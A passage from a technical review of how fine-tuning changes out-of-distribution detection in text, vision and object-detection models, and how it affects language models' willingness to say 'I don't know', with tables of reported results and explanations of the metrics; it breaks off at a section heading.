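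BERT-base and RoBERTa-large showed the same trade-off. Before fine-tuning, FPR95 under background shift was 60.61% for BERT-base, 58.72% for RoBERTa-large and 29.90% for RoBERTa-base, but afterwards it was between 81% and 85% for all three. How much a model lost therefore depended mainly on how good it had been before. RoBERTa-large started out worse than RoBERTa-base, so these results give no reason to expect that size alone solves the problem.

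### The same rates applied to 10,000 inputs

Suppose a specialist receives 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are foreign. An engineer sets the threshold to accept 95% of the 9,800 ID inputs, and resets it after fine-tuning. At the average rates that Chen and colleagues found with Mahalanobis distance, the results would be:

| Shift | Model | Foreign inputs accepted | Foreign inputs rejected | ID inputs wrongly rejected |
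|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Base model | 60 | 140 | 490 |
| Background | Specialist | 162 | 38 | 490 |
| Semantic | Base model | 141 | 59 | 490 |
| Semantic | Specialist | 68 | 132 | 490 |

The threshold fixes the number of ID inputs wrongly rejected at 490. Under background shift, someone checking the rejected inputs would find that about 22% are foreign before fine-tuning, but only about 7% afterwards.

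If the 200 foreign inputs were a mixture, fine-tuning would increase the number accepted whenever more than about 42% were background shifts. Engineers rarely know that share in advance. The errors also differ in severity, because only background shifts have a correct label among those the specialist can give.

### Sentence length and word order

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning discards general properties of a text that don't help to predict its label. To test this, they fitted two probes to copies of RoBERTa taken at successive points during its fine-tuning on SST-2, one to predict the length of a sentence and the other to predict whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They trained each probe on 100,000 sentences and tested it on another 10,000. As fine-tuning went on, RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews tended to rise, while the accuracy of both probes and the AUROC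 for detecting IMDB reviews gradually fell. Chen and colleagues saw similar trends on the other background-shift datasets.

This correlation is weak evidence of a cause. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other. The probe may also have become less accurate only because the information is harder for a small classifier to extract. Regularised fine-tuning gives better evidence because it intervenes in the training. It is meant to preserve the pretrained features, and it recovered part of the lost detection. But it preserves many features at once, so the result supports the general idea of feature distortion without showing that length or word order in particular matters.

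Length is a particular concern because it differs so much within the background-shift pairs. IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 reviews, and the Wikipedia comments average 68 tokens against 17 for the tweets. In the semantic-shift pairs, the averages differ by at most two tokens. A program that only counted words might separate SST-2 from IMDB quite well, so the base model's near-perfect score on that pair doesn't show that it recognises an unfamiliar style of writing. Repeating the experiment on reviews of equal length would help show whether it does.

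### Text from a different dataset

Uppaal and colleagues compared three ways of training RoBERTa-base, each for ten epochs:

- Cross-entropy alone.
- Task-adaptive pretraining, which first continues the model's original training on text from the new task (predicting hidden words) and then fine-tunes with cross-entropy.
- Supervised contrastive learning, which adds a second loss that pulls texts with the same label together in feature space and pushes texts with different labels apart.

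The tests used three kinds of unfamiliar text. The OOD inputs for a classifier that sorts 20 Newsgroups posts by topic included RTE, a set of passages paired with statements that may or may not follow from them. A sentiment classifier trained on IMDB was tested on SST-2 reviews, and a news classifier on articles from the same NewsCategory dataset in classes left out of training. The table shows the FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance.

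| ID data → OOD data | Base model (%) | Cross-entropy (%) | Task-adaptive (%) | Contrastive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0 | 28.5 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| NewsCategory → unseen classes | 93.9 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |

The contrastive loss did best on RTE and worst on SST-2, so none of the three methods is a dependable way to avoid the damage. Most of these results come from single runs. Uppaal and colleagues give three-run averages for two of the 20 Newsgroups pairs, but these match the single-run results to every decimal place, so they are little help in judging how much results vary between runs.

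Whether further training appears to help or hurt detection can depend on the score used. Between the first and tenth epochs of cross-entropy training on IMDB, the AUROC for detecting SST-2 fell from 95.1% to 89.3% with Mahalanobis distance but rose from 69.9% to 78.1% with softmax confidence. Softmax confidence was still the worse detector after the tenth epoch.

#### One cluster becomes many

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the losses to how fine-tuning rearranges the features. In the base model, all the newsgroup posts form a single cluster, well away from other kinds of text. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into one for each topic. The fine-tuned model can only partly match a passage from RTE to one of these topics, so it places the passage between the most similar clusters. Distance from the newsgroup posts is then a less reliable sign that the passage comes from outside the domain.

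Their measurements of angles in feature space support the first part of this account. In the base model, the centres of the newsgroup topics were only 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from its own topic's centre, so the topics overlapped almost completely. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the centres were 91 degrees apart and a typical post was 20 degrees from its topic's centre.

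The same process explains why the unseen news classes became easier to detect. In the base model, they sat among the familiar classes in a single news cluster. Once fine-tuning had moved the familiar classes apart, many of the unseen articles no longer fitted any of them. Uppaal and colleagues found that OOD articles were 0.1 degrees further from the nearest class centre than ID articles before fine-tuning, and 12 degrees further after one epoch.

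The averages don't fully account for the losses, however. Between the first and tenth epochs on 20 Newsgroups, the topic clusters tightened from 24 degrees to 14, and the average gap between ID posts and RTE passages widened from 27 degrees to 30. Both changes should have made RTE easier to detect, yet FPR95 rose from 22.1% to 28.5%. FPR95 depends on the foreign passages closest to a cluster, which an average may not reflect.

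#### Two meanings of "semantic shift"

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning helps with semantic shift and Uppaal and colleagues found that it hurts, but the two papers use the term differently. Chen and colleagues apply it to new classes within the same dataset. Uppaal and colleagues also apply it to text from a different dataset with different labels, such as RTE, where the source and style change as well as the topic. The table matches their terms and shows the effect of fine-tuning on FPR95.

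| Unfamiliar text | Chen and colleagues | Uppaal and colleagues | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labels, different source | Non-semantic shift | Background shift | Much worse |
| Different labels, different source | Cross-task | Out-of-domain semantic shift | Worse |
| New classes, same source | Semantic shift | Same-domain shift | Better |

The papers agree once their terms are matched. Chen and colleagues also ran cross-task tests, and the average FPR95 rose from 17.90% to 32.29% after fine-tuning. Both papers tested a model fine-tuned on IMDB against SST-2, where FPR95 rose from 1.54% to 47.78% in one and from 0.4% to 61.8% in the other. The direction of the change depended on whether the foreign text came from a different source than the training data, which usually makes it far-OOD, or from the same source, which makes it near-OOD.

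Many of the pairs can't show whether fine-tuning would help or hurt on a moderately difficult pair, because their base models score near one extreme. A base model with an FPR95 of 0% can only get worse, and one at 93.9% has almost no room to do so. The choice of datasets could therefore explain the pattern, but two of the pairs that Chen and colleagues tested count against this. The Jigsaw specialist got worse at detecting tweets even though its base model was already poor at it (73.65%), and the ROSTD specialist improved even though its base model was already fairly good (31.33%).

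### Larger language models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated the comparison on LLaMA, Meta's family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used LoRA to fine-tune the smallest model to write the correct label as text, so it kept its original output layer. The table shows FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance, averaged over five seeds.

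| ID data | OOD data | LLaMA-7B before (%) | LLaMA-7B after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Other tasks | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Other tasks | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Half of the banking requests in CLINC | The other half | 56.8 | 23.1 |
| Half of the travel requests in CLINC | The other half | 68.0 | 4.5 |

Near-OOD detection improved, as it had for RoBERTa, but detection of text from other tasks got only slightly worse. The model's size may not be the main reason. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA's output layer with a new classifier and trained on SST-2, every detector did worse than it had under the text-writing method, and the distance scores declined most. This is the result we would expect if training with a new classifier distorts the model's features.

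The worst loss found in RoBERTa occurred when a model fine-tuned on SST-2 received IMDB reviews. Liu and colleagues left this pair out of their LLaMA study because both datasets concern sentiment. None of their other pairs keeps the labels the same while changing the source, so the study did not test background shift on its own and doesn't show that larger models avoid this loss.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning helps less as models grow. With cosine distance, a score based on the angle between feature vectors, the untuned 65-billion-parameter model had an FPR95 of 20.0% on banking requests and 7.6% on travel requests. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had 14.7% and 4.9%. They did not fine-tune the largest model, so how much it would have gained is unknown. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*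 (2026) reports that frozen features from the Qwen3 language models rival or beat methods that use fine-tuning.

#### Comparing the two models' likelihoods

In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on unlabelled in-distribution text. They then divided the probability the base model gives a text by the probability the fine-tuned model gives it. A high ratio suggests that the text is out-of-distribution, because fine-tuning did little to make it more probable.

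The ratio of the fine-tuned model's likelihood to the base model's removes a serious problem with text length. Suppose the base model gives every token an average log-probability of −3. A 289-token newsgroup post then totals −867 and a 19-token film review −57, so the foreign review looks far more probable than the familiar post. If fine-tuning raises the average for newsgroup posts to −2.5 and leaves the reviews unchanged, the post gains 144.5 and the review gains nothing, which correctly marks the review as foreign. In the actual experiment with 20 Newsgroups and SST-2, Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.8% with likelihood alone, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, and 100% with the ratio.

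The ratio performed worse on harder cases. On unknown requests in CLINC, it reached an AUROC of 91.7%, compared with 98.2% for an earlier method that uses a classifier trained with labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 specialised in mathematics. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated a percentage of states and answered 30. When calculated on the questions, the ratio had an AUROC of only 13% for distinguishing such general-knowledge questions from the mathematics problems MetaMath was built for. Calculating it on the model's answers instead raised the AUROC to 61%, which is still weak. For a model specialised in law, the answer ratio reached 89% on the same general-knowledge questions.

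These results show that a specialist and its base model, used together, can provide a strong signal that a text is outside the specialist's domain. They don't show whether the specialist alone recognises such texts better or worse than its base model, because the score is computed from both.

The more recent *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Anthropic's Claude on CLINC. RoBERTa caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope requests and Claude caught 85.6%. The gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining and much else. Part of the gap also comes from Claude rejecting inputs more readily. The paper's F1 scores, which combine the share of out-of-scope requests caught with the share of rejections that were correct, imply that about 98% of RoBERTa's rejections were correct, against 84% of Claude's. With a stricter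 threshold, RoBERTa would have caught more out-of-scope requests but also rejected more valid ones.

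## Image classifiers and object detectors before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning affects image classifiers in much the same way as text classifiers. It usually helps them detect new classes from a familiar source, but often makes them somewhat worse at detecting images from other sources. Object detectors must also find an object before a score can be used to reject it, and after narrow fine-tuning, several became much worse at finding objects outside their new vocabulary.

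### New classes from the same source

Early evidence that fine-tuning helps came from vision transformers, image models that cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model does words. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that fine-tuning all the weights of a large vision transformer is important for detecting near-OOD images. A common test treats CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. The two sets share no classes, but a CIFAR-10 truck looks much like a CIFAR-100 pickup truck. According to *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), the best method on this test at the time combined several vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and scored images by Mahalanobis distance.

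Measuring the effect of fine-tuning requires testing the same model with and without it. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of several models on five datasets (textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects). They randomly split each dataset's classes into a known half and an unknown half, so that both kinds of image came from the same source. For DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, the average AUROC for separating known from unknown classes with a nearest-neighbour score was 79.8% when the model was frozen and 88.6% after 25 epochs of full fine-tuning on the known classes.

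Fine-tuning also narrowed the differences between base models. Among frozen models, the best AUROC from large-scale pretraining was up to 10 points higher than the best from ordinary ImageNet pretraining. After fine-tuning, the difference was less than 6 points. Models with weaker pretraining therefore had more to gain from fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues' results with LLaMA also suggested.

#### How close frozen models now come

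If better pretraining reduces the benefit of fine-tuning, a good enough base model might not need it. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil tested 59 pairings of a frozen model with a detection task, 51 in vision and 8 in language. ReSCOPED, a small detector trained without class labels on frozen features from the large version of DINOv3, reached an AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, close to the scores of Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

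A much simpler score gave similar results elsewhere. It is a Mahalanobis distance that uses one average for all ID images instead of one per class, so it needs no labels either. The table shows its AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3. The last column uses ID images from 200 ImageNet classes and averages the results for two sets of near-OOD images.

| Frozen model | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-200 vs near-OOD (%) |
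|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 86.4 | 70.7 |
| DINOv3 base | 92.3 | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 large | 97.0 | 88.7 |

Near-OOD detection therefore does not require fine-tuning, at least on the CIFAR test. But Barkley and colleagues compared a new frozen model, DINOv3, with older fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning might improve DINOv3 further, as it improved DINOv2 by almost 9 points on the five datasets. DINOv3's ImageNet-200 result leaves plenty of room for improvement.

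Their language results have the same limitation. In detecting unknown requests in CLINC, frozen Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 90.3%, against 82.1% for the best fine-tuned version of BERT, a much smaller and older model. The fine-tuned BERT was better at telling film reviews from other kinds of text, with 98.1% against 95.1%.

### Images from other sources

Cappio Borlino and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the pictures' style. They trained on known classes in five visual styles, then tested on both known and unknown classes in a sixth, such as clip art. In this test, a detector should accept the known classes despite their new style, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted a text classifier to reject inputs with a background shift.

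Fine-tuning DINOv2 improved AUROC from 71.3% to 74.8% but worsened FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted when 95% of known images are accepted, from 80.8% to 83.2%. The scores of typical known and unknown images moved further apart, but the lowest scores among known images fell into the range of the unknown ones. Accepting 95% of known images therefore required a lower threshold, which let in more unknown images. Untuned CLIP had the best AUROC, 81.7%. It compared each image only with the names of the known classes, so the style of the training images couldn't affect the result.

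When the ID data were all thousand ImageNet classes and the OOD images came from separate collections, fine-tuning worsened DINOv2's AUROC and FPR95. The frozen model had an AUROC of 92.5% and an FPR95 of 31.6% when images were scored by their distance to the class averages. After fine-tuning, the best AUROC from any score was 90.4% and the best FPR95 was 41.6%. Fine-tuning a second large model, BiT, slightly improved its AUROC but slightly worsened its FPR95.

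*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a smaller DINOv2. The table shows FPR95 before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The softmax results for the base model apparently come from a head trained on its frozen features.

| OOD images | Nearest neighbour, before (%) | Nearest neighbour, after (%) | Softmax, before (%) | Softmax, after (%) |
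|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 3.01 | 5.67 | 9.05 | 25.02 |
| Places (scenes) | 42.78 | 43.25 | 52.58 | 57.09 |
| SUN (scenes) | 35.96 | 36.42 | 49.45 | 53.65 |
| Textures | 35.30 | 28.04 | 52.32 | 48.79 |

With both scores, detection got worse on three of the four datasets. Zhao and colleagues conclude that simply fine-tuning such a model degrades detection, but their nearest-neighbour results are weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests, because two of the three losses are under half a point and they don't report how much results vary between runs. Detection on Textures improved by 7 points, enough to lower the average FPR95 from 29.27% to 28.34%, although the average AUROC fell by less than half a point.

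The softmax losses are larger, and the loss on iNaturalist is serious. After fine-tuning, the softmax score accepted a quarter of the iNaturalist images, up from 9%, while the nearest-neighbour score still rejected about 94% of them. The features therefore still contained most of the information needed to reject these images, but the softmax score didn't reflect it well. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.7% to about 86% over the same training, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

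It's unclear why the nearest-neighbour losses were smaller here than in the experiment by Cappio Borlino and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues trained only the head for the first three epochs, which should limit feature distortion if Kumar and colleagues are right, but the two experiments also differed in model size and scoring. ImageNet is also too broad to represent a narrow domain well. A model fine-tuned on its thousand classes of animals, vehicles and household objects may keep many features that a model trained only on metal faults would lose.

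### Light tuning of CLIP

CLIP can be adapted without changing its image features. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, Ming and Li (2023) tested several methods that keep both of CLIP's encoders frozen. CoOp, for instance, replaces the words "this is a photo of" with four trainable vectors, so training changes only CLIP's description of each class. CoCoOp also adjusts those vectors for each image.

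Their simplest score is the similarity between an image and the nearest class description:

$$S_{\text{MS}}(x) = \max_k \cos\big(h(x), t_k\big)$$

Here $t_k$ is the feature vector of the text describing class $k$. CoOp changes only $t_k$, so, like linear probing, it cannot distort the image features $h(x)$.

Ming and Li gave each method 16 training images per class. With Caltech-101, a varied set of object photographs, as the ID data, the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets fell sharply:

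| Method | What it trains | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | Nothing | 37.96 |
| TipAdaptor | Nothing (stores the example images) | 13.86 |
| TipAdaptorF | The stored image features | 14.78 |
| CoOp | The prompt | 8.35 |
| CoCoOp | The prompt, adjusted to each image | 5.94 |

TipAdaptor does no training. It stores the features of the example images and increases each new image's score by its similarity to them. This gained 24 points, compared with 32 for CoCoOp. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having examples of the in-distribution data, which untuned CLIP lacked, rather than from training.

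The OOD images showed the same kinds of species, scenes and textures as those in the DINOv2 experiments. Most are far-OOD for a classifier of everyday objects, and they are even further from the other ID datasets. For car models and pet breeds, untuned CLIP already had an average FPR95 of 0.07%, which left almost no room for improvement. These results show that light tuning can preserve or improve far-OOD detection, but they provide little evidence about near-OOD images and none about full fine-tuning.

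Geng and Chen (2024) report in *Model Reprogramming Outperforms Fine-tuning on Out-of-distribution Data in Text-Image Encoders* that the usual ways of adapting CLIP, including full fine-tuning, linear probing and prompt learning, can make out-of-distribution detection worse than in the untuned model. They fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet and scored images by softmax confidence. They prefer reprogramming, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains changes to its inputs.

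Geng and Chen attribute the harm to distorted representations, but distortion can't explain any harm from linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged. Their findings don't necessarily contradict Ming and Li's on prompt learning, because the two studies used different scores and mostly different in-distribution data. The choice of score matters because fine-tuning can harm softmax confidence far more than it harms a distance score, as the DINOv2 results show.

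#### Confidence that drifts after accuracy levels off

The length of training matters too. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned CLIP on some of the car models in a dataset and tested it on others at every epoch. They used MaPLe, which tunes prompts for the text and image encoders, and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

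At first, fine-tuning improved accuracy and calibration on the unseen car models. Accuracy then changed only gradually, but calibration error rose as the logits kept moving away from those of the original CLIP. In later epochs, accuracy on the unseen models also declined. Andreassen and colleagues found a similar peak partway through training when they measured accuracy on shifted images.

In this experiment, the user gives CLIP the names of the "unseen" classes at test time, so each photograph has a correct label among the options and does not need to be rejected. Calibration error also does not measure separability, since a uniform rise in confidence would leave AUROC unchanged. The result still matters to anyone who rejects images below a fixed confidence, because a threshold chosen early in training may be wrong by the end, even if accuracy has barely changed.

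### Objects that never get a box

An object detector marks regions of a photograph that may contain an object, then gives each one a label and a score. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) asked whether narrow fine-tuning makes detectors worse at marking objects that have no label in the new domain.

They judged each box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area that it shares with the true box divided by the total area that the two cover:

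$$\text{IoU}(r, b) = \frac{\text{area}(r \cap b)}{\text{area}(r \cup b)}$$

Suppose an object fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector draws a box of the right size 20 pixels too far to the left. The two squares share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. That box would pass a threshold of 0.5 but fail one of 0.7.

Bui and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained detectors (Faster R-CNN, OWLv2, RF-DETR and YOLOX) on very small datasets. The two main datasets each had 247 images and 22 classes. One showed objects on a tabletop, photographed from a robot's wrist, and the other showed car parts and damage. They tested the detectors on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, using 21,861 objects whose classes were not labelled in any of the fine-tuning datasets. The base models had learned to detect all these classes in pretraining, so the test measured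 how much of that ability remained after fine-tuning.

Their measure, coverage, is the share of these objects that at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes fits:

$$C_\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_{300}} \text{IoU}(r, b) \ge \tau\Big]$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the set of true boxes, $\mathcal{R}_{300}$ is the set of the detector's top 300 boxes for the image, and $\tau$ is the IoU threshold. The label the detector gives each box doesn't matter. Coverage fell in every case, as the following averages over five runs show.

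| Detector | Fine-tuned on | Coverage before, IoU 0.5 (%) | Coverage after, IoU 0.5 (%) | Points lost at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Tabletop | 95.10 | 85.14 | 17.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | Car parts | 95.10 | 78.71 | 30.08 |
| OWLv2 | Tabletop | 97.96 | 78.00 | 52.24 |
| RF-DETR | Tabletop | 98.46 | 97.17 | 5.12 |
| RF-DETR | Car parts | 98.46 | 92.60 | 12.00 |
| YOLOX | Tabletop | 92.09 | 82.34 | 12.87 |
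| YOLOX | Car parts | 92.09 | 74.13 | 23.79 |

OWLv2 lost more coverage than any other detector in the table. At IoU 0.5, the number of objects without a matching box rose from about 450 to about 4,800. At IoU 0.7, coverage fell from 90.06% to 37.82%. Individual runs lost between 9.5% and 33.9% of their coverage at IoU 0.5, so the average is only a rough guide to what another run would lose. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because coverage fell in all 96 comparisons when Bui and colleagues repeated the test on two other collections of photographs.

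#### Coverage is not rejection

A detector cannot flag an unfamiliar object unless it draws a box around the object, and even then it may give the box a familiar label. If a factory's detector boxed a glove and labelled it a dent, the glove would be treated as a familiar object.

Coverage therefore limits how many unfamiliar objects a system can reject. Even if an OOD score correctly rejected every unfamiliar object with a box, a system built on the fine-tuned OWLv2 would fail to reject 22% of all unfamiliar objects at IoU 0.5, compared with 2% for the base model. If the score wrongly accepted 30% of the boxed unfamiliar objects for both models, these figures would rise to about 45% and 31%. Fine-tuning may also change the score, but Bui and colleagues did not test an OOD score.

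#### Losing the name and losing the box

Average precision, the usual measure of a detector, is high only if the detector locates objects and names them correctly with few false alarms. OWLv2 accepts class names as text, so Bui and colleagues could test the fine-tuned model on the COCO classes missing from its fine-tuning data. Its average precision on these classes fell by 87%, from 55.64 to 7.17, but its coverage at IoU 0.5 fell by only a fifth. The detector still drew boxes around most of the objects but could no longer name them reliably.

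OWLv2 also lost a larger share of its average precision than of its coverage when only some of its layers were fine-tuned. This held at all six depths tested, although at one depth the difference was only 0.62 points. The result comes from one detector and one domain. The other three detectors replace their list of class names during fine-tuning, so their fine-tuned versions cannot name a COCO class that isn't on the new list.

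#### Boxes ranked too low

Much of the loss at IoU 0.5 comes from counting only the top 300 of the 8,400 candidate boxes that YOLOX produces for each image. In three runs that Bui and colleagues scored with and without this limit, YOLOX lost 10.50 points on the tabletop domain and 17.82 on car parts with the limit, but 0.82 and 2.36 without it. The fine-tuned model still drew boxes around nearly all the objects it had covered before, but it ranked many of those boxes too low to be in the top 300.

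At IoU 0.7, between a third and a half of YOLOX's loss remained even with every candidate included, because the boxes had moved. Similarly, raising Faster R-CNN's limit from 300 boxes to 3,000 closed about 70% of the gap at IoU 0.5, but only about 30% at IoU 0.7.

This matters for the comparison with RF-DETR, which seems to have lost very little coverage on the tabletop domain. RF-DETR produces only 300 candidates, so all of them count, however low they rank. Its small loss may therefore partly reflect how coverage is defined. The main results also leave out objects smaller than 1,024 square pixels. In one run, RF-DETR lost 1.73 points on the larger objects but 13.10 points on those under 256 square pixels.

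An adjustment that preserves the order of the boxes' scores cannot bring a low-ranked box into the top 300. Bui and colleagues point out that this rules out the kind of rescaling Mai and colleagues (2024) used to undo much of the apparent loss on classes absent from fine-tuning. An engineer could keep more boxes, but most of the extra ones would contain no object, and a later step would have to sort through them.

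#### In-domain accuracy gives no warning

OWLv2's average precision on the tabletop images rose from 63.79 to 79.77 while its coverage fell, so testing only on the new domain would have shown a clear improvement.

Two versions of YOLOX show how little that check reveals. Both had an average precision of 18.16 on the car images, but their coverage at IoU 0.7 was 61.13% and 72.50%, a difference of 11.37 points. The lower figure comes from a model trained with a penalty for moving away from its pretrained weights. The higher one is less certain, because Bui and colleagues read it off a curve they made by mixing pretrained weights back into a fine-tuned model, and no second training run reached that exact point. Coverage varied by only 2.25 points among five ordinary fine-tuning runs, although the most accurate run had the lowest coverage.

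Choosing the most accurate model can reduce coverage. Among pairs of YOLOX models with different numbers of trained layers, the more accurate model had the higher coverage at IoU 0.5 in only 12% to 21% of pairs. For RF-DETR, accuracy was little better than chance as a guide to coverage.

#### What causes the loss

Unfamiliar inputs affect a detector's loss function but not a classifier's. If a training image contains a mug and "mug" isn't one of the 22 labels, training treats the mug as background and lowers the score of any box around it. This explains some of the fall in coverage, but most of it has another cause. Bui and colleagues trained YOLOX and Faster R-CNN with such regions left out of the loss whenever the base model scored them as likely objects. This recovered only 4.6% to 15.7% of the lost coverage at IoU 0.5. Doing the same in a second part of Faster R-CNN raised its recovery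 to about 20%.

The loss of coverage may be due less to the missing labels than to the change in the photographs. COCO also contains 2,225 objects whose classes are in the tabletop vocabulary, and Bui and colleagues measured coverage on those too. At IoU 0.7, OWLv2 lost 42 points on these familiar classes, compared with 52 on the unfamiliar ones. For the other three detectors, the loss on familiar classes was between 70% and 80% of the loss on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning on tabletop images evidently made the detectors worse at locating objects in everyday photographs, whether or not the objects' classes were in the tabletop vocabulary.

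The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the base model learned earlier. On 752 categories from LVIS, a more finely labelled collection, three detectors lost 2.75 to 9.31 points of coverage at IoU 0.5 on the 61 categories they had learned in pretraining, but gained 2.51 to 4.51 points on the other 691. Text classifiers showed a similar pattern under background shift, where the models that had been best before fine-tuning lost the most. A rule based only on earlier coverage correctly predicted which group of categories would gain and which would lose, so part of the explanation may be that well-covered categories have more to lose.

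An earlier finding seems to conflict with these results. Wu and colleagues (2025) taught new classes in several steps to two-stage detectors, in which one part proposes regions and another classifies them. According to Bui and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that forgetting came from the part that classifies regions, not the part that proposes them. But Wu and colleagues used images from one source and changed only the labels, whereas Bui and colleagues also changed the images. Both results could be right if new labels mainly impair classification and a new kind of photograph also impairs the placement of boxes. The large losses on familiar classes fit that explanation, but testing it properly would require changing the labels and the images separately.

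The size of the risk to the factory is therefore uncertain. A glove on the conveyor belt would be photographed with the same camera and lighting as the training images, which is closer to the conditions that Wu and colleagues tested, so a fine-tuned detector might draw a box around the glove and label it a dent more often than the COCO results suggest.

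## Whether language models still say "I don't know" after fine-tuning

A language model can reject a question by saying that it doesn't know the answer. Chat models usually learn to do this in the general training that follows pretraining. Several studies find that further training on a narrow set of questions makes them do it less often. The reported declines range from a point or two to a complete loss, and they seem to depend largely on what the training rewards when the model doesn't know the answer.

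### How researchers test abstention

A test of abstention needs questions that the model cannot properly answer. Common kinds are:

- Questions about invented things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq".
- Questions about events after the model's training data ended.
- Questions with a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- Questions that leave out a necessary detail, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight.

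A model could pass any such test by declining every question, so a good test also includes answerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) uses both kinds and reports recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains) and precision (the share of its abstentions that were appropriate). Suppose a test has 100 questions of each kind. A model that always says "I don't know" has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 50%. A far more useful model, which abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones, has a recall of 60% and a precision of 92%.

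*DeclineCraft* (2026) shows that recall alone can be misleading. Its tests include Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain when the documents supplied with a question don't contain the answer. Fine-tuning raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. It abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. The comparison is a little unfair to Trust-Align because the benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which Trust-Align had learned not to give.

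*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) instead sorts ordinary questions into known and unknown by whether the model answered them correctly before fine-tuning. This tests ignorance of real facts, but a lucky guess counts as knowledge, and the labels become outdated if fine-tuning teaches the model new facts or makes it forget old ones.

Models can abstain for reasons other than ignorance. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option can make models abstain on problems they can solve. Comparisons of abstention before and after fine-tuning therefore need to use the same prompt wording.

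### Three sets of memorised facts

Shen and colleagues found the most complete loss of "I don't know" responses. They fine-tuned the chat models Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each of three sets of facts that the models could not have known: 400 questions and answers about contracts between invented companies, 4,000 about invented authors, and a set about real news from the first half of 2025, after both models' training data ended. The fine-tuned models reproduced the answers almost perfectly, with a word-overlap score of at least 0.995 out of 1.

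Shen and colleagues then asked 187 questions about other invented things. Twenty people judged the responses. An abstention counted only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to the content of the question. The table shows the share of responses that passed.

| Base model | Fine-tuning | Contracts (%) | Authors (%) | News (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | LoRA | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
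| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 4.7 | 15.2 | 5.8 |

An automatic search for common admissions of ignorance also found none after full fine-tuning, so the strict rule for counting abstentions doesn't explain the zeros. LoRA preserved slightly more abstentions but did little to prevent their loss.

In one example, the question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, and the correct answer is Pope Francis. The original Llama model replied that it knew of no such announcement and asked for more context. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. The LoRA version named Ringo Starr. Neither answer relates to contracts, so the fine-tuning had done damage well beyond the subject of its training data.

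#### Why this is a severe test

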